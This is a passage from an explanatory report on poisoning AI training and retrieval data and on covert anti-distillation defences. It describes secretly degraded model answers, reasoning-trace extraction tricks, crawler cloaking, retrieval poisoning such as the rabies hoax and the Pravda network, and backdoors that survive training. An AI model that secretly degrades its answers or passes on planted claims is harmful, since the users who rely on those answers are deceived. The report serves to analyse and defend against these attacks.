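A few months later, Anthropic announced a policy of secretly weakening some answers for a different purpose. One paragraph in the 319-page system card (the safety documentation) for Claude Fable 5 said that Anthropic would limit the model's usefulness for tasks involved in building frontier language models, such as work on pretraining pipelines, without telling the user. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which mentions altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and fine-tuning a small part of it. Anthropic expected this to affect about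 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The policy targeted people who wanted help with AI research, some of whom might never train on Claude's answers. In the same passage, Anthropic said its safeguards against distillation were visible to users.

AI researchers objected within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else's.

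Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. From then on, it sent flagged requests to an older model and told the user each time. It explained that it had hidden the limits because people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so one that withstands this takes longer to build. A hidden safeguard can also be narrower and affect fewer innocent users. Anthropic now called its choice of secrecy "the wrong tradeoff". Its explanation, which Willison reproduces, applies equally to altered outputs.

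### The advice to "subtly alter responses"

Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American developers to make hidden changes of their own. Their advisory recommends three immediate actions: detect suspicious accounts and prompts, share information with other companies, and "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". The alterations are meant to reduce what copiers gain.

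The word "suspected" sets a low bar. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a stricter version of the recommendation, in which a provider alters its answers only to "high-confidence" malicious requests, without telling the user. The lower bar would expose many more innocent customers to altered answers, because far more people look suspicious than are copying a model. The advisory is only a recommendation, so it isn't evidence that any company alters its answers.

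The agencies want the changes to be subtle because copiers react to obvious ones. According to the advisory, copiers switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them, and they run "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures.

The changes would probably have to be very small to escape detection. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of test questions correctly, and altered answers lower that to 72%. A copier that compared a suspect account with a clean one would need to ask each about 440 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the score fell only to 79%, the copier would need about 26,000 questions for each account. A company that collects millions of answers could run either test. A developer could make detection harder by altering answers on only a few topics, but then most of the answers the copier collected would be unaltered.

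### Helping the reader but not the student

Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make its outputs less useful for copying its models "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Researchers have tried several ways of doing this.

The simplest way to alter answers is to reword them. *DistillGuard* (2026) describes a test in which a second model paraphrased each answer at one of three strengths before it was sent. The paraphrasing is meant to keep roughly the same meaning for a reader, while a student model learns a noisier version of how the teacher model writes and reasons.

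Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how the teacher chooses each word. Normally, a model gives every possible next word y a probability p(y) and picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) gives a formula for the altered probabilities, which amounts to

new probability of y ∝ p(y)<sup>1/τ</sup> × e<sup>λΔ(y)</sup>

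τ is the temperature, a standard setting that controls how varied the model's writing is. Δ(y) estimates how much training on the word y would harm a student model, and λ sets how strongly that estimate influences the choice of word.

Suppose the teacher would continue a solution with one phrase 60% of the time and another 40%, and the second is worse for a student to learn from. If τ = 1 and λΔ is 0.69 for the second phrase and zero for the first, the second phrase's weight doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, and the probabilities become 43% and 57%. Either phrase may read well, but over thousands of words these shifts make the answers worse to learn from.

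The developer can't measure Δ on the copier's model, which it doesn't have, so it uses a stand-in called a proxy student. It first works out g, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights would most increase its errors on a chosen kind of task. It then moves the weights a tiny distance ε along that direction, and the same distance the opposite way, and compares how likely the proxy finds the word each time:

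Δ(y) ≈ [log q<sub>+</sub>(y) − log q<sub>−</sub>(y)] / 2ε

Training on a word pushes a student's weights towards values that make the word more likely. If the word is more likely when the proxy is worse at the task (q<sub>+</sub>) than when it is better (q<sub>−</sub>), training on it should make a student worse. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), making this comparison requires running the proxy twice for every word the teacher writes, which adds to the computation needed for each answer.

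Readers also get worse answers. As λ rises, the teacher's accuracy falls, though more slowly than the student's. The altered text often contains recurring noise, which may irritate customers and which copiers can use to detect the alterations. *Hiding in Plain Sight* therefore designs its alterations with detectability in mind. It treats the problem as a contest in which the developer chooses from the changes it is willing to make and tries to maximise the errors of even a well-trained student. By that standard, antidistillation sampling is short-sighted, because it tries to make each answer as harmful as possible without considering the dataset as a whole.

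*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a cheaper defence that steers the teacher model into a mixture of writing styles. Student models trained on its answers did worse on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

### Cleaning up altered answers

A copier that notices something odd about its data can try to repair it. *Antidistillation is Cheap* tested one such repair with DIPPER, a program that rewords and reorders whole paragraphs. Student models trained on the paraphrased answers still did badly. But DIPPER is several years old, and the paper treats rewriting by a modern language model as the stronger attack. Any company able to train a competitive model already has a modern language model to do the rewriting.

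*The Distillation Game* (2026) argues that most tests of these defences assume a passive copier that trains equally on everything it collects. A real copier can discard suspicious answers and give more weight to the most useful ones, so a defence that works against a passive copier may fail against a selective one.

Javaheri and colleagues found a more serious weakness. Earlier tests had measured the student right after distillation, but developers usually then train it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The team applied antidistillation sampling to a teacher with 1.5 billion weights, distilled its answers into a student with 0.5 billion weights, and then trained the student with reinforcement learning.

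| Strength of alteration | Teacher's loss of performance | Student after distillation | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Worse than a student with clean data | About the same as a student with clean data |
| Mild | 30% | Worse | About the same |
| High | 86% | Worse | Still worse |

At the low and mild levels, the student ended up better than one that had reinforcement learning without distillation, so the copier still gained from using the poisoned answers. Only the highest level did lasting harm, and at that level the teacher's answers were so bad that no customer would pay for them. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

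Their explanation is that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes those successes regular. A student that solves a problem on only one attempt in 20 still has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts, which is enough for reinforcement learning to work with. An alteration that makes the student less reliable may leave those rare successes in place.

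This experiment used tiny models and maths problems whose final answers a computer can check. Legal drafting and medical advice are harder to check, which gives reinforcement learning a weaker signal, so altered answers on those subjects might do more lasting damage. A frontier developer could also afford a better proxy student. Still, reinforcement learning undid the alterations here that were mild enough for a business to use.

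### Withholding the reasoning

A developer can also give copiers less to learn from without giving them anything false. The leading companies already hide the model's reasoning trace and show users a summary. Copiers respond by trying to trick the model into revealing the full trace.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports "early evidence" that its new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens is 10 to 100 times lower than before, the same range.

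The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn gives the fullest account of how this works. In its report, 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes three layers, none of which involves altered answers:

- Anthropic restricts who can use stored reasoning and how. On its newer models, API accounts (those that connect to Claude from their own software) opened after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation, which copiers had used to coax out hidden reasoning. Older models can't read newer models' reasoning.
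- Classifiers block attempts to extract reasoning, such as a request to translate it into another language. They wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests.
- Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and have to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

Some of these rules close known loopholes. Javaheri and colleagues describe an attack, from a 2026 study led by Panfilov, in which a cheaper model from the same family read out a stronger model's encrypted reasoning word for word. According to an Anthropic help page, on several recent models only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. A copier whose account is banned therefore can't move its stored conversations to a new one.

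OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar approach, which combines model training, safeguards on each request and investigations of whole campaigns. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in the company's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

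A 90% fall in harvested data doesn't make a copied model 90% worse. A campaign that once yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens would still yield 15 to 40 billion after a 90% cut, roughly the size of the Olmo 3 dataset, and 1.5 to 4 billion after a 99% cut. These figures are only a rough guide, because Anthropic measured reasoning and the token estimate covered whole exchanges. Anthropic also can't count harvesting it doesn't detect, and a copier can move to a competitor with weaker defences.

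Researchers also disagree about how much a copier gains from the hidden reasoning. According to 许, Anthropic found that a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a software repair test, against 71.8% for one trained on summaries. Javaheri and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. They had a small, untrained helper model expand each summary and answer into a full line of reasoning, trained a student on the result and then applied reinforcement learning. The student improved about as much as one trained on the real reasoning.

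OpenAI found that students trained on exact traces kept an advantage even after some reinforcement learning. The results may differ because OpenAI tested coding and defensive security, while Javaheri and colleagues tested maths on small models. O'Shei describes OpenAI's reinforcement learning as "lightweight", and longer training might have closed the gap. If Javaheri and colleagues are right about larger models, summaries protect much less than the companies' own figures suggest. Javaheri and colleagues expect more from defences that examine requests in batches, because copying can be seen in the pattern of requests but seldom in a single one.

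Withholding also burdens honest users. O'Shei objects that people pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong. Anthropic's new rules require some developers to update the software they have connected to Claude, and customers who trigger a block by mistake still get a bill. Anthropic also turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic. But a customer who gets a summary or a refusal knows something is missing.

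### Self-defence or sabotage

Altered answers count as data poisoning under this report's definition because the developer intends them to make another company's model worse. The developer can still argue that self-defence justifies the poisoning.

There are good reasons to serve altered answers to copiers. A copier that uses fraudulent accounts has broken its agreement with the developer, and it takes in the altered answers only because it chose to copy them. Banning accounts isn't enough on its own. Anthropic found that when it banned one, another took its place. If an alteration is hidden, the copier may spend weeks and a lot of money on data of little use before it finds out. Anthropic also argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a less capable copy could be safer for the public.

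However, an alteration that lowers a student's general ability may also make it less reliable at refusing dangerous requests. The studies described here measured maths scores, which don't show whether this happens.

The strongest objection to altering answers is that some would go to wrongly suspected customers. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a copier, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would flag 900 from copiers and 999 from other people, so more than half the altered answers would go to innocent customers. If copiers sent one request in 100, that share would fall to about 10%. Estimating the share therefore requires an estimate of how common copying is, as well as the detector's false alarm rate.

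The customers most at risk are those whose work resembles copying. For example, a university team that asks a model to mark 40,000 exam answers and explain each mark sends thousands of near-identical prompts that request reasoning. If the developer blocks the team, the team can complain and get the block lifted. Hidden alterations may instead lead the team to publish wrong results, and the developer never receives the complaint that would help it correct its detector.

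| Response to a suspected copier | What the copier notices | What happens to an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the account | The ban, so it opens another account | Loses the service and can complain |
| Send the request to a weaker model, with a notice | The notice | Gets a weaker answer and knows it |
| Show only a summary of the reasoning | The missing detail | Can't check the full working |
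| Alter the answer in secret | Nothing, until its quality checks find a drop | Relies on a worse answer without knowing it |

Resellers make the problem worse because copiers can mix their requests with those of ordinary customers. A developer that alters every answer it sends to a reseller's accounts then misleads those customers too. Some of them may be breaking the developer's rules by using the service at all, but they aren't training a competing model.

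The people who use the copied model have done nothing wrong either. A clinic might choose a cheap model to summarise patients' records without knowing that its maker had trained it on altered answers. If the alterations made the model bad at arithmetic, the clinic could get a dose wrong. More effective poisoning makes this kind of harm more likely.

The effect of the alteration on the answer also matters. An answer in an odd style can still be correct, whereas a false statement about drug doses can hurt whoever reads it. A backdoor would be worse still, because the developer that hid it could later make the copied model misbehave for the rival's customers, which goes well beyond protecting its own work. Further training might not remove the backdoor. Earlier experiments found that clean post-training did little to remove some backdoors from an agent, and reinforcement learning on maths problems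 would never set off a secret trigger.

Developers also have a commercial interest in deciding who counts as an attacker. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, so a rule against copying also protects its market position. The criticism of the Fable 5 policy was largely about this, and it would apply more strongly to a company that secretly altered its rivals' data.

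On the current evidence, secretly altering answers is hard to justify. The effects of mild changes may not last through a copier's later training, and strong changes would ruin the service for anyone flagged by mistake. Withholding reasoning and blocking accounts also have drawbacks, but they mislead nobody. Altering answers would be easier to justify if a developer limited it to accounts already linked to a copying campaign, changed only style or detail, kept every statement true and told customers in general terms about the practice. Whether a developer may lawfully alter a paying customer's answers is a separate question.

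### Testing a claim of altered answers

A customer who suspects a developer of altering the answers they receive can send the same few hundred questions, all with known answers, through their own account and a separate one, ideally opened by somebody else. Both accounts should be tested at the same time, because developers update their models often. A consistent gap in scores is good evidence that the developer treats the accounts differently, but it doesn't prove poisoning. The accounts may be on different plans, or a reseller may be passing off a cheaper model as the one it advertises.

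A general drop in quality is much weaker evidence. Goldman reports that earlier in 2026, Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code in ways that developers said made it worse. Those developers were ordinary customers, and the change had no reported connection to copying.

A copier that believes a rival has poisoned its model is in a more awkward position, because its best evidence would be the saved answers, which it can't produce without revealing that it copied them. So even a successful attack of this kind might never lead to a public complaint.

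## Recognising false pages served to crawlers by publishers, protesters and states

A developer can give a suspected copier altered answers because it sees which account is asking. Website owners can similarly give altered pages to the companies that collect them, because each request to their server includes the visitor's network address and usually the name of the visiting program. The server can send one page to OpenAI's GPTBot and another to a person with an ordinary browser.

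### How a crawler gets a different page

Search marketers use the term "cloaking" for serving false pages to crawlers, and some did it to Google long before chatbots existed. A site can still detect a crawler that hides its name, for example when the crawler opens hundreds of pages a minute or follows links that people can't see.

The two copies can differ even when the server sends everyone the same file, because a browser runs the scripts in a page and many crawlers don't. Many news sites send the full article with a script that hides it from non-subscribers. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, Common Crawl's crawler never runs that script, so it collects articles that readers have to pay for. A site owner could use the same method to plant false text, with a script that hides it from readers but not from these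 crawlers.

A newspaper that printed false articles for everyone would soon lose its readers, but showing them only to crawlers costs it almost nothing.

The separation isn't perfect, though. OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search, so a false page could lead to the newspaper's readers getting a wrong answer that cites the newspaper as its source. Anything sent to Common Crawl's crawler also reaches everyone who uses the archive, including university researchers.

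### Comparing the crawler's copy with a reader's

A developer can look for cloaking by reopening a sample of pages in an ordinary browser, from an unrelated network address, and comparing the text with what its crawler collected. In *Poison Fountain*, a thread that atomic128 started on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter pointed out that a single paid subscription would be enough to check a newspaper this way.

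The sample needn't be large. If a share f of a site's pages is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

With 1% of pages false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding one. With 10% false, 29 checks are enough.

Most differences between the two copies will be innocent. News pages change through the day, shops show different prices in different countries, and many sites test two headlines at once. The developer should fetch both copies at the same time, fetch each twice to see how much the page varies anyway, and look for changed facts rather than changed layout.

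A better test for pages that exist only for crawlers is whether a person could have reached them by clicking visible links. Comparing the crawler's copy with a browser's doesn't help, since a browser sent to the same address may get the same text.

### Decoys for crawlers that ignore the rules

Publishers who send crawlers to decoy pages are mostly trying to protect work they sell. PPC Land cites research by Reisner, who found millions of articles from newspapers and magazines such as The New York Times and The Economist in Common Crawl's archives.

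The best-known decoy comes from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that blocking a crawler prompts its operator to try another route. When AI Labyrinth detects a crawler that ignores a customer site's rules, it instead adds hidden links to the site's pages. The links lead to pages that a language model wrote in advance, and the crawler wastes time and computing power collecting them. No person would follow these links four pages deep, so Cloudflare also uses the visits to identify crawlers and recognise them on other sites.

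Cloudflare didn't want to spread misinformation, so the decoy pages it serves to crawlers contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site. A model trained on them wouldn't learn anything false. The pages also carry an instruction that keeps search engines from listing them, so they shouldn't appear in search answers.

Cloudflare says the decoys significantly reduce a crawler's ability to gather useful training data, but it gives no measurement of this or of any effect on a model. The decoys probably do little damage to a model. In the experiments on corrupted text described earlier, filling a tenth of a training set with random junk did about as much harm as deleting that tenth, and accurate prose on the wrong subject should do less harm than junk.

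Cloudflare's documentation page *AI Labyrinth* still described the feature in August 2026. The hidden links carry a "nofollow" tag, a request that crawlers not follow them. A developer that finds the linked pages in its data should check its crawler before it looks for an attacker, because a crawler that obeyed the site's rules would rarely have seen them.

Some publishers may go further and plant false information. *Czas zatruć AI. Gamers Nexus zastawia pułapki na boty kradnące ich dane*, a reader's post on the Polish link-sharing site Wykop, describes a video in which the hardware reviewer Gamers Nexus says it hides poisoned data in its charts, supposedly causing bots to give biscuit recipes instead of frame rates. This is weak evidence because it is a viewer's summary of the reviewer's own account. If it is accurate, a bot that reads the chart and answers with a recipe has been misled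 through retrieval.

### Pictures that look different to a model

Artists can't easily send crawlers a different file, because other people copy their pictures from site to site. In 2023, researchers at the University of Chicago produced two programs that alter the picture itself in ways that a person should barely notice but that affect how a model processes it. Wilkowski (2026) explains in *AI poisoning* that Glaze is meant to make an artist's style harder to copy, while Nightshade is meant to interfere with training on the picture. An image generator trained on enough altered pictures of dogs, for instance, might draw something else when asked for a dog.

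Wilkowski summarises a later study which found that protections of this kind give artists a false sense of security, because simple processing, such as resizing the picture, can bypass them. The artist has to publish the picture with one chosen protection, and someone who wants to copy the style can then try different methods until one works.

The study tested whether people could still imitate a protected style, so it is only indirect evidence about Nightshade. But Nightshade has the same disadvantage, since an artist can't update pictures that a developer has already downloaded. Wilkowski also doubts whether Glaze, which its makers designed with Midjourney and Stable Diffusion in mind, would work on newer models such as GPT and Gemini. There appears to be no public evidence that either program has damaged a commercial image generator.

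### Poison Fountain

The people behind Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, want to damage AI whether or not a developer pays for its data. According to Landymore, the project's website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species. A member argued that "what's left is weapons" because regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

Website owners who join the project hide its links in their pages, where crawlers will follow them and readers won't notice. The project promises a practically endless supply of faulty code. Members of a related Reddit community, r/PoisonFountain, want to serve a terabyte of it a day by the end of 2026. At about four characters per token, that is 250 billion tokens a day, enough to equal a 5-trillion-token training set every 20 days.

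That figure measures what servers send out. Crawlers may visit the same traps repeatedly, and developers discard most of what they collect. Nobody appears to have measured how much of this code has entered a training set, or shown that it has made a model worse.

The finding that 250 documents can create a backdoor offers Poison Fountain little support. A Hacker News commenter who described it as the research behind the attack also noticed the mismatch. In that research, every poisoned document taught the model to respond to the same trigger in the same way. Poison Fountain's code has no trigger and changes from one visit to the next, so its errors don't all push the model in one direction. The better comparison is the small coding model that became clearly worse only when altered code made up 10% of its fine-tuning data, a share that a volunteer project would struggle to reach.

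The commenters disagreed about how easily developers could remove the code. Several thought that basic statistics, or a small language model asked whether the text made sense, would catch nearly all of it. Another posted a neatly formatted sample with many sensible-looking comments but wrong physical constants and swapped arithmetic signs, and challenged the others to spot the errors at a glance. Statistics that detect gibberish could easily miss errors like these.

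The project's openness helps developers, who can collect the same samples and train a filter on them. Website owners, however, take a risk by joining. One commenter warned that a site passing on whatever the project's server sends could end up hosting material its owner would never have accepted.

### The rabies hoax

The Reddit group behind the false story of Donald Trump's death from rabies, r/poisonai (shortened to r/poison by AdNews), posts absurd claims openly rather than hiding them from human readers. *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, in Tom's Guide, gives the example of a ruling that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company had taken no action against the group "because it is clearly satire". People who visit the page can see that, but an assistant that retrieves a single post may miss the context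 that shows it is a joke.

The rabies story started as a Reddit joke but no longer looked like one when it reached DuckDuckGo's users. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. Tom's Guide calls WKNA49 an official news channel that reported the death as if it were real. A filter against Reddit content would have let this article through.

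The evidence suggests that DuckDuckGo's Search Assist retrieved the hoax about Trump's death from the web rather than learning it in training, although AdNews describes the model as having "absorbed" the claim. Search Assist scans the web and writes a short answer from what it finds, according to DuckDuckGo's help pages. The hoax dated Trump's death to 7 June, and Dellinger (2026) wrote about the error on 25 June in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, leaving hardly any time to train and release a new model. DuckDuckGo also relies on models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, and it fixed the answer without any of them having to retrain. The company said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked".

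404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes an experiment at Cornell University in which Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov tested research agents, assistants that search the web and write answers with citations. The agents cited sites with user-written content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, in about half of all queries. The team simulated adding promotional text to Reddit comments, without posting on the live site, and found that as few as 13 words could change an answer. Text that closely resembled the user's question worked especially well.

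The Cornell team changed comments as the agent retrieved them, so the experiment doesn't show how often a new comment would reach an agent. The rabies hoax shows that it can happen, at least when somebody searches for an event that honest sites have no reason to describe.

### The Pravda network

States want chatbots to repeat their version of events. The best-documented attempt is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. In a March 2025 audit listed in the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 domains aimed at 49 countries. It also cited an estimate that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

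The network copies from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes nothing of its own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Anyone can open its pages, but few people do. The Decoder cites traffic data that put one of the network's sites at fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

Researchers infer the network's purpose from this mismatch between output and audience. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be trying to influence chatbots instead of individual readers. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls that purpose almost certain. Publishing millions of articles that nobody reads may also help the network keep its funding. As *LLMs grooming or data voids?* observes, Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and an article count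 is an easy figure to show funders.

### How often chatbots repeat its claims

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, found a rate of 5%. The study tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 with 13 questions on 22 April 2025, asking each question four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site.

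The study criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, and for choosing obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards. It also objects that NewsGuard counted some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. Neither percentage is an estimate of what ordinary users see, because both teams asked only about claims they already knew to be false.

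The smaller study attributes the problem to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Its main evidence is the kind of question that led chatbots to cite the network.

| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| About very specific claims in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
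| About false claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |

The researchers argue that successful manipulation would have produced citations for all three kinds of question, but that doesn't follow. Planted text probably has most influence where it makes up a large share of the text on a subject, so a deliberate flood would also show up first in answers about obscure claims. A data void explains why the flood works there, but the flood may still be deliberate. The researchers accept that people can create data voids artificially.

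Its figures also don't explain most of the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, but nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came from Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The other false answers may reflect training data, pages that the chatbot read but didn't cite, or guesswork. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help to distinguish these causes.

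Copilot's citations could still mislead people. Of the 30 answers that cited the Pravda network without supporting its claim, about a third treated its sites as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly warned that a Pravda site was a source of disinformation.

### What reached the training data

The 2026 DFRLab audit found pages in Common Crawl from the Pravda network and from Glassbridge, a group of pro-Chinese sites. It also reports signs that language models have taken in such material. The pages' presence in the archive shows that a crawler collected them, but they would still have to pass each developer's filters to enter training data.

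If all 3.6 million articles from 2024 entered Common Crawl and were kept at the average rate for Olmo 3's web text, about one in 80, roughly 45,000 would remain. That is 0.0014% of the web documents in Olmo 3's training mix. If every article were kept, the share would be 0.11%. The real share should be well below 0.11%, because the network copies the same stories across many sites and duplicates are removed.

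Even the lower share is close to the 0.001% at which medical misinformation measurably increased harmful answers in an earlier experiment, so it might affect answers about a story that hardly anyone else has covered.

The network's claims can also enter training data through more reputable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's domains cited as sources on Wikipedia and in the notes that X users add to misleading posts. A list of blocked domains would remove the network's own pages but not a Wikipedia sentence based on one of them.

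Honest publishers may be helping the network by blocking AI crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) suggests that training data may shift towards low-quality or polarised text because some sites block these crawlers and others don't. A newspaper that blocks them withholds its own account of a disputed event, while a propaganda site has a strong incentive to let them in.

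A developer needs a list of domains to check its own data. Searching addresses for "pravda" misses the network's sites with other names and catches unrelated newspapers such as Ukrainska Pravda. Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, started with that word and then compiled a list of 306 domains from published research to search Common Crawl's copies from 2013 to 2024. A developer would have to keep such a list up to date, since the network continues to add sites.

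### Poisoning as protest

Some people defend data poisoning as a protest against AI companies, which took people's work without asking or paying. Wilkowski describes an article in The Conversation that presents it as civil disobedience, in the tradition of strikes, boycotts and Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat. The article cites an estimate that generative AI threatens nearly 2.5 million jobs in Britain. Lawsuits are slow and robots.txt is only a request, so defenders see damaging a dataset as one of the few penalties a single artist can impose.

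Poisoning might also push companies to pay for data. The maker of one crawler trap, called Aaron in Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, argues that every worthless page costs the collector money. If collecting without permission becomes expensive enough, companies may prefer to ask. A Hacker News commenter compared poison to copy protection, since those who pay would get the real data. That argument fits a publisher that offers a licence, but not Poison Fountain, which offers no way to pay for clean data.

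The main objection to poisoning is that users bear much of the harm. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine didn't collect anybody's work, and may not know that the answer could come from a planted page. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". Some protesters accept this harm because they want people to stop trusting chatbots, but a wrong answer about a dose can hurt somebody before it changes public opinion. Protesters who practise civil disobedience have also usually acted openly and been prepared to answer for what they did, whereas anonymous poison works best if nobody finds it.

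False pages probably harm small and open developers more than the companies that protesters target. A large company can license text and pay staff to clean its data, while open projects depend heavily on Common Crawl. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), about an open model meant to represent languages more equally, describes the extra work that the Pravda network caused. The team removed the network's domains and added a special filter for Russian text on certain political topics. Such filters also risk discarding honest writing, which matters more in languages with little text to spare. One Hacker News commenter asked whether Poison Fountain would strengthen the few companies that already dominate the market. However, nobody has measured who loses most, and developers can share blocklists to divide the work.

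Resisting crawlers is easiest to justify with decoys like Cloudflare's, which use accurate text and appear only to crawlers that have already ignored a site's rules. Serving false statements to every crawler is much harder to justify, because the publisher can't control who will eventually rely on them. Whether either practice is lawful is a separate question.

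## Checking suppliers, staff and user feedback

Data suppliers, employees and users deal directly with the developer, which gives them access that a publisher showing false pages to a crawler doesn't have. A supplier's work goes straight into post-training, bypassing the filters for web text. An employee can change the data or software during a training run, and a user's ratings may influence how the next version of the model answers.

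### When a rival buys into a supplier

AI developers pay labelling companies to write good answers for a model to learn from and to judge the model's own answers. The workers include historians and scientists, and one label can cost as much as $100, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). A labelling company often works for several competing developers at once. It knows which customer will receive each batch, so it could spoil only one customer's data. One supplier could also easily reach the 10% share at which altered code harmed a small coding model. Suppliers are normally deterred from doing this because they want every customer to come back.

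In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which labelled data for Meta and several of its competitors, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The deal gave Scale a conflict of interest. Google, Scale's largest customer, had spent about $150 million there in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Reuters' sources said that Google now planned to leave and that Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back.

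OpenAI's finance chief first said that the company would keep using Scale. Days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out the work (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). A spokesperson said the wind-down had begun before Meta's investment because OpenAI needed more specialised data. OpenAI's departure is therefore weaker evidence of alarm than Google's.

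Scale's customers feared a leak. They often gave Scale's workers unreleased products and confidential data, from which Meta could have learned what its competitors were planning. Neither Reuters nor Metz reports any allegation that Scale or Meta tampered with a customer's data.

Scale's reply also dealt with leaks. Lennon and Levinson (2025), in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, promised that Meta would have no access to other customers' confidential information and that Scale would keep each customer's data separate. Wang stayed on the board, subject to rules on conflicts of interest. Scale's interim chief executive repeated in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta had no preferential access. Such promises restrict who can read the data, but they don't help a customer who suspects the labels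 are wrong, because the people who write labels must be able to change them.

Sabotage would have been a poor risk for Meta. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion, so a scandal that halved Scale's value would have cost Meta about $7 billion on its stake alone. Customers were already leaving over the mere possibility of a leak. A labeller who takes a bribe has far less to lose, and so does a supplier about to go out of business. An honest supplier can also do harm unknowingly if its workers copy answers from a rival's model through a reseller and the rival has altered those answers.

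### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024, ByteDance dismissed Keyu Tian, an intern in its commercial technology team. ByteDance said that Tian had tampered with a research project's code in June and July because Tian was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, according to TechNode (2024). This was the kind of sabotage between colleagues that Lazear described, in a team whose members competed for computing power, and no rival company was involved.

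The scale of the damage is disputed. Fortune (2024) reported social media claims that the interference caused as much as $10 million in damage and involved more than 8,000 processors. ByteDance called such figures exaggerated and said the interference had not affected its commercial projects or online services (TechNode, October 2024). The company then sued Tian for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, plus costs and a public apology.

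Tian gave a different account on a podcast in October 2026. According to Tian, another intern had been taking computing power and stopping colleagues' jobs, so Tian used a script written with ChatGPT to halt that intern's programs about five times in ten days. iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) reports that Tian admitted this was wrong and called it a "vigilante act".

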